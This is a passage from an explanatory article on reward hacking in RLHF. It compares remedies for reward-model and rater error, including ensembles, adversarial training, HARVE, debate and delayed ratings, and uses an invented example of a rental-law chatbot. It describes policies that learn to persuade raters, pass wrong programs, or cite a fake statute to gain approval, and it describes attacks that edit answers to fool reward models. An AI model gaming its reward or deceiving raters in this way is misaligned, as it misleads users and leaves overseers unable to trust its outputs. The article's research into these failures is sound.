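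The program control also helps answer an objection by Chandna and colleagues, who point out that the policy could write at most 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. If the control had the same limit, as seems likely, the limit alone can't explain why evaluators accepted so many more wrong programs after the main training.

The control doesn't separate reward-model error from rater error, because rewarding correctness removes both. The main study does allow that comparison, and approval by real evaluators rose there too, so the policy had exploited mistakes that people make.

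### Repairing one error can feed the other

A reward model that predicts raters more exactly also reproduces their mistakes more exactly. In the rental example, repairing the reward model removed the stock phrases but tripled the share of answers with the fake statute. Improving only the raters has a similar side effect. Suppose the developers give their raters a legal database, and the share who choose the fake-statute answer over the reference falls from 90% to 50%. The reward model learns this, but it still overrates the stock phrases. With the same starting policy and $\beta = 0.05$, training then gives these results:

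| What the developers repair | Accurate | Stock phrases | Fake statute | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% | 67% | 25% | 0.34 |
| Reward model only | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0.42 |
| Raters only | 11% | 89% | 0% | 0.35 |
| Both | almost 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 |

Either repair alone mostly moves the policy from one bad answer to the other. The numbers are invented and the example has only two exploits, so real repairs won't be as all-or-nothing. But the example shows why a remedy that works against the failure it targets may hardly improve the final policy.

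### Remedies for reward-model error

Apart from collecting fresh labels, the simplest remedy is to stop training early. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a run in which a small summarization policy reached its best gold score at a KL divergence of about 100 and then got worse. Developers without a gold model need new verdicts to find that peak. If the policy is learning to persuade, the usual raters' approval keeps rising after true quality has started to fall, so a developer who waits for approval to drop will stop too late. Developers can limit both failures by stopping when the experts' verdict drops.

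Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. A cautious developer might use the lowest of the scores. Here is how three invented reward models, all trained on the same raters' verdicts, might score the rental answers:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Stock phrases | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
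| Fake statute | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Using the lowest of the three models' scores catches the stock phrases, which only one model overrates, but not the fake statute, which all three overrate. For the same reason, averaging scores did not eliminate the lists and long summaries in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

Even against reward-model error, ensembles have a mixed record. Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles reduced overoptimization, as measured by a gold model. The 2026 paper on reward hacking compared one of the Coste group's methods, which lowers an answer's score when the reward models disagree, with ordinary reinforcement learning and the paper's own new method. The table shows how often a gold model preferred the policy's answer to a human-written reference.

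| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary | Ensemble of three | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
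| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

The ensemble did worse than ordinary training on all the summaries and better on both sets of instructions. The ensemble was at a disadvantage because its members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable. However, larger members did not help with the smallest policy.

The new method uses a single reward model and changes how the policy learns from it. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers. Training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. The difference from the average is the answer's *advantage*, $A_j$. An error in the reward model does the most damage when it gives the advantage the wrong sign, because training then reinforces an answer it should discourage.

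The method estimates how easily that sign could flip. A reward model's last step multiplies an internal description of the answer, $h_j$, by a list of weights. The smallest change in those weights that would bring the advantage to zero has the size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h} \rVert}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the group's average description. Training then multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, an answer with $\Delta_j = 1$ keeps 90% of its influence, one with $\Delta_j = 0.1$ has none, and one with $\Delta_j = 0.05$ pushes the policy in the opposite direction.

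On the smallest policy, the method beat even a perfectly timed early stop. The gains were largest when the reward model had little training data. The method still needed a KL penalty, because the gold score collapsed when the penalty was very weak. One rival method did better on the summaries by Qwen2.5 1.5B, at 78.3%. The researchers also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which developers can't do in practice.

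Developers can't use a gold model to measure how this method affects rater error. The method reduces the influence of scores that a slightly different reward model would reverse. If most raters approve fake statutes, the reward model has probably learned to reward them strongly enough that a slight change wouldn't reverse their scores, so those scores would keep most of their influence.

### Repairing the reward model itself

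In adversarial training, developers attack their own reward model and train it to resist those attacks. Tamber and colleagues altered answers in several ways during training and penalized the reward model whenever an altered answer outscored its original. They then attacked the trained model by editing rejected answers until the edited answers outscored the preferred ones.

| Edits used in the attack | Success before | Success after |
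|---|---|---|
| Typos, and duplicated, deleted or swapped words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen with the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Replacements that fit the context | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The attacks also needed more edits to succeed, and the reward model lost almost no accuracy on ordinary benchmarks. It improved least against the replacements that read most naturally. A policy that starts out fluent is more likely to find natural wording than typos, so that result may be the most relevant to ordinary training.

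Tamber and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter policy against the hardened reward model. An AI judge compared its answers with those of a policy trained against the ordinary reward model. The judge preferred the first policy's answers in about 46% of comparisons and the second's in 40% to 43%, and the rest were ties. The policy trained against the hardened model also stayed closer to its starting point. The gain is small, and no human raters took part, so it isn't known whether people would notice it.

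Developers can also use a reward model's own scores to search for its mistakes, as Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. One policy, trained on the raters' preferences, writes answers that should be good, while the search steers each word towards a low score. Another policy, trained on the reversed preferences, writes answers that should be bad, while the search steers towards a high score. Whenever a good answer scores below a bad one, the researchers add the pair to the training data with the good answer marked as better. They did this for only 5% of the original pairs. On average, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy when the researchers added padding, repetition, capital letters or misspellings to answers.

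This method treats an answer as good if it resembles the answers that raters chose. If raters chose answers with fake statutes, the first policy will write more such answers, and the repair will train the reward model to score them higher. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that developers could have people label the newly found answers, but the same raters would probably approve the fake statutes again.

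Liu and colleagues used expert judgment instead. For their legal and policy questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a particular flaw. Their repair, HARVE, needs no further training. It looks at the pairs in which the reward model scores the flawed answer higher and averages the difference between its internal descriptions of the two answers. This gives a direction for each type of flaw. HARVE then removes those directions from the weights $w$ that produce the final score:

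$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

The matrix $P$ picks out the part of $w$ that lies along the flawed directions, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to subtract. Liu and colleagues report that, across eight reward models, the repair added 21.1 percentage points to the share of pairs in which the sound answer scored higher on the targeted types of flaw, which was 13.7 points more than fine-tuning on the same examples added. (The results they list for individual models average about 24 and 17 points.) They also say that every model improved on other types of flaw, but their figures show small declines for three of the eight. They haven't tested whether a policy trained against a repaired reward model gives better answers.

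HARVE can correct mistakes that a reward model copied from its raters because its examples come from attorneys. Adversarial training could do the same with expert labels. Whether repairing the reward model reduces harm from rater error therefore depends on who judged the answers. A successful repair of this kind will also look like a failure on the usual benchmark. If the fake statute's score drops to its true quality of 0.3 while 90% of ordinary raters still choose it, the reward model will predict those raters' choices very badly.

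### Giving raters more time and better sources

Letting people check answers properly should reduce rater error, and Wen and colleagues' study suggests that this requires both time and sources. The evaluators in the question-answering experiment had the whole passage but only three minutes, enough to read about a fifth of it at an ordinary pace. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model had no time limit but, according to Chandna and colleagues, didn't have the whole text. Training against that reward model led to the largest rise in evaluators' errors. The setup had other flaws, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but neither time nor access alone gave much protection against error.

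Careful checking means fewer labels for the same money, but the loss may be modest. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, cutting 300,000 comparisons to 30,000 lowers the achievable gain by only about 10%. The formula doesn't account for the benefit of better labels. Giving each label ten times as much attention is probably worthwhile if it removes a serious rater error.

Better-informed ratings can be harder for the reward model to predict, however. If raters look up every statute but the reward model receives only the answer, its input may contain two citations in the same format, one approved and one rejected, with nothing to explain the difference. At best, the model can learn how often such citations are fake. Developers who give raters a source should therefore give it to the reward model as well.

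### AI assistance and debate

AI systems can help raters find mistakes, but raters may trust them too much. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes experiments in which people judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI fact-checker. On the difficult cases selected for these experiments, the fact-checker alone was less accurate than the people it was supposed to help. Its verdict could have misled them, though the search results and quotations it gathered might still have been useful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people working with an AI system that is usually right, and likewise concludes that it is difficult to give human judges meaningful help.

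An assistant that writes critiques faces the same difficulty, since a persuasive critique can lead a rater to abandon a correct verdict. Wen and colleagues also note that most research on such tools doesn't test them on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The hope is that each side will expose the other's mistakes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic, such as supersonic aircraft, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, and chose again. For comparison, other participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements, whether or not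 it was true.

| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, several judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both improvements with debate were statistically significant. But 57.6% accuracy is a poor basis for training labels, since guessing would be right half the time. The debate group also started lower than the adviser group, so it had more room to improve. It finished about 9 points ahead, but with 507 participants spread over five experiments, that gap could easily be due to chance. The results are better evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs than that it beats a single adviser by any particular amount.

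Carro and colleagues found less benefit for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more optimistic about AI judges that label answers for training. It also cites Engels and colleagues' comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

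The human experiment used debaters that had not been trained to win. If developers reward debaters for winning, training may teach them whatever persuades the judge. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wells and others in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another 2026 study, Kenton and others found less reward hacking with debate than with ordinary training on AI feedback. Debate can therefore reduce reward hacking, but developers still need to apply the three-way test to its judges.

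### Waiting for the consequences

Raters could also judge an answer after seeing its consequences, as Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025. The tenant who loved the fake statute may think differently once the landlord's lawyer has replied. Suppose 90% of tenants initially prefer the answer with the fake statute to a reference answer, but only 5% of those who discover the mistake still do. If an accurate answer wins 70% of its comparisons with the reference, it will have the higher win rate once about 24% of tenants discover the mistake before rating. The remedy can work without every tenant discovering the mistake, but it doesn't help with mistakes that almost nobody discovers.

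Late ratings have biases of their own. A tenant may win the dispute for unrelated reasons and credit the chatbot, while one who loses may stop using it and never rate the answer. The wait also increases reward-model error, because the labels describe an old policy. On the weekly schedule that Anthropic used in 2022, a rating that arrives after three months would apply to a policy about a dozen versions old. Developers could use immediate ratings to keep the reward model up to date and a smaller number of late ratings to check whether the immediate ones can be trusted.
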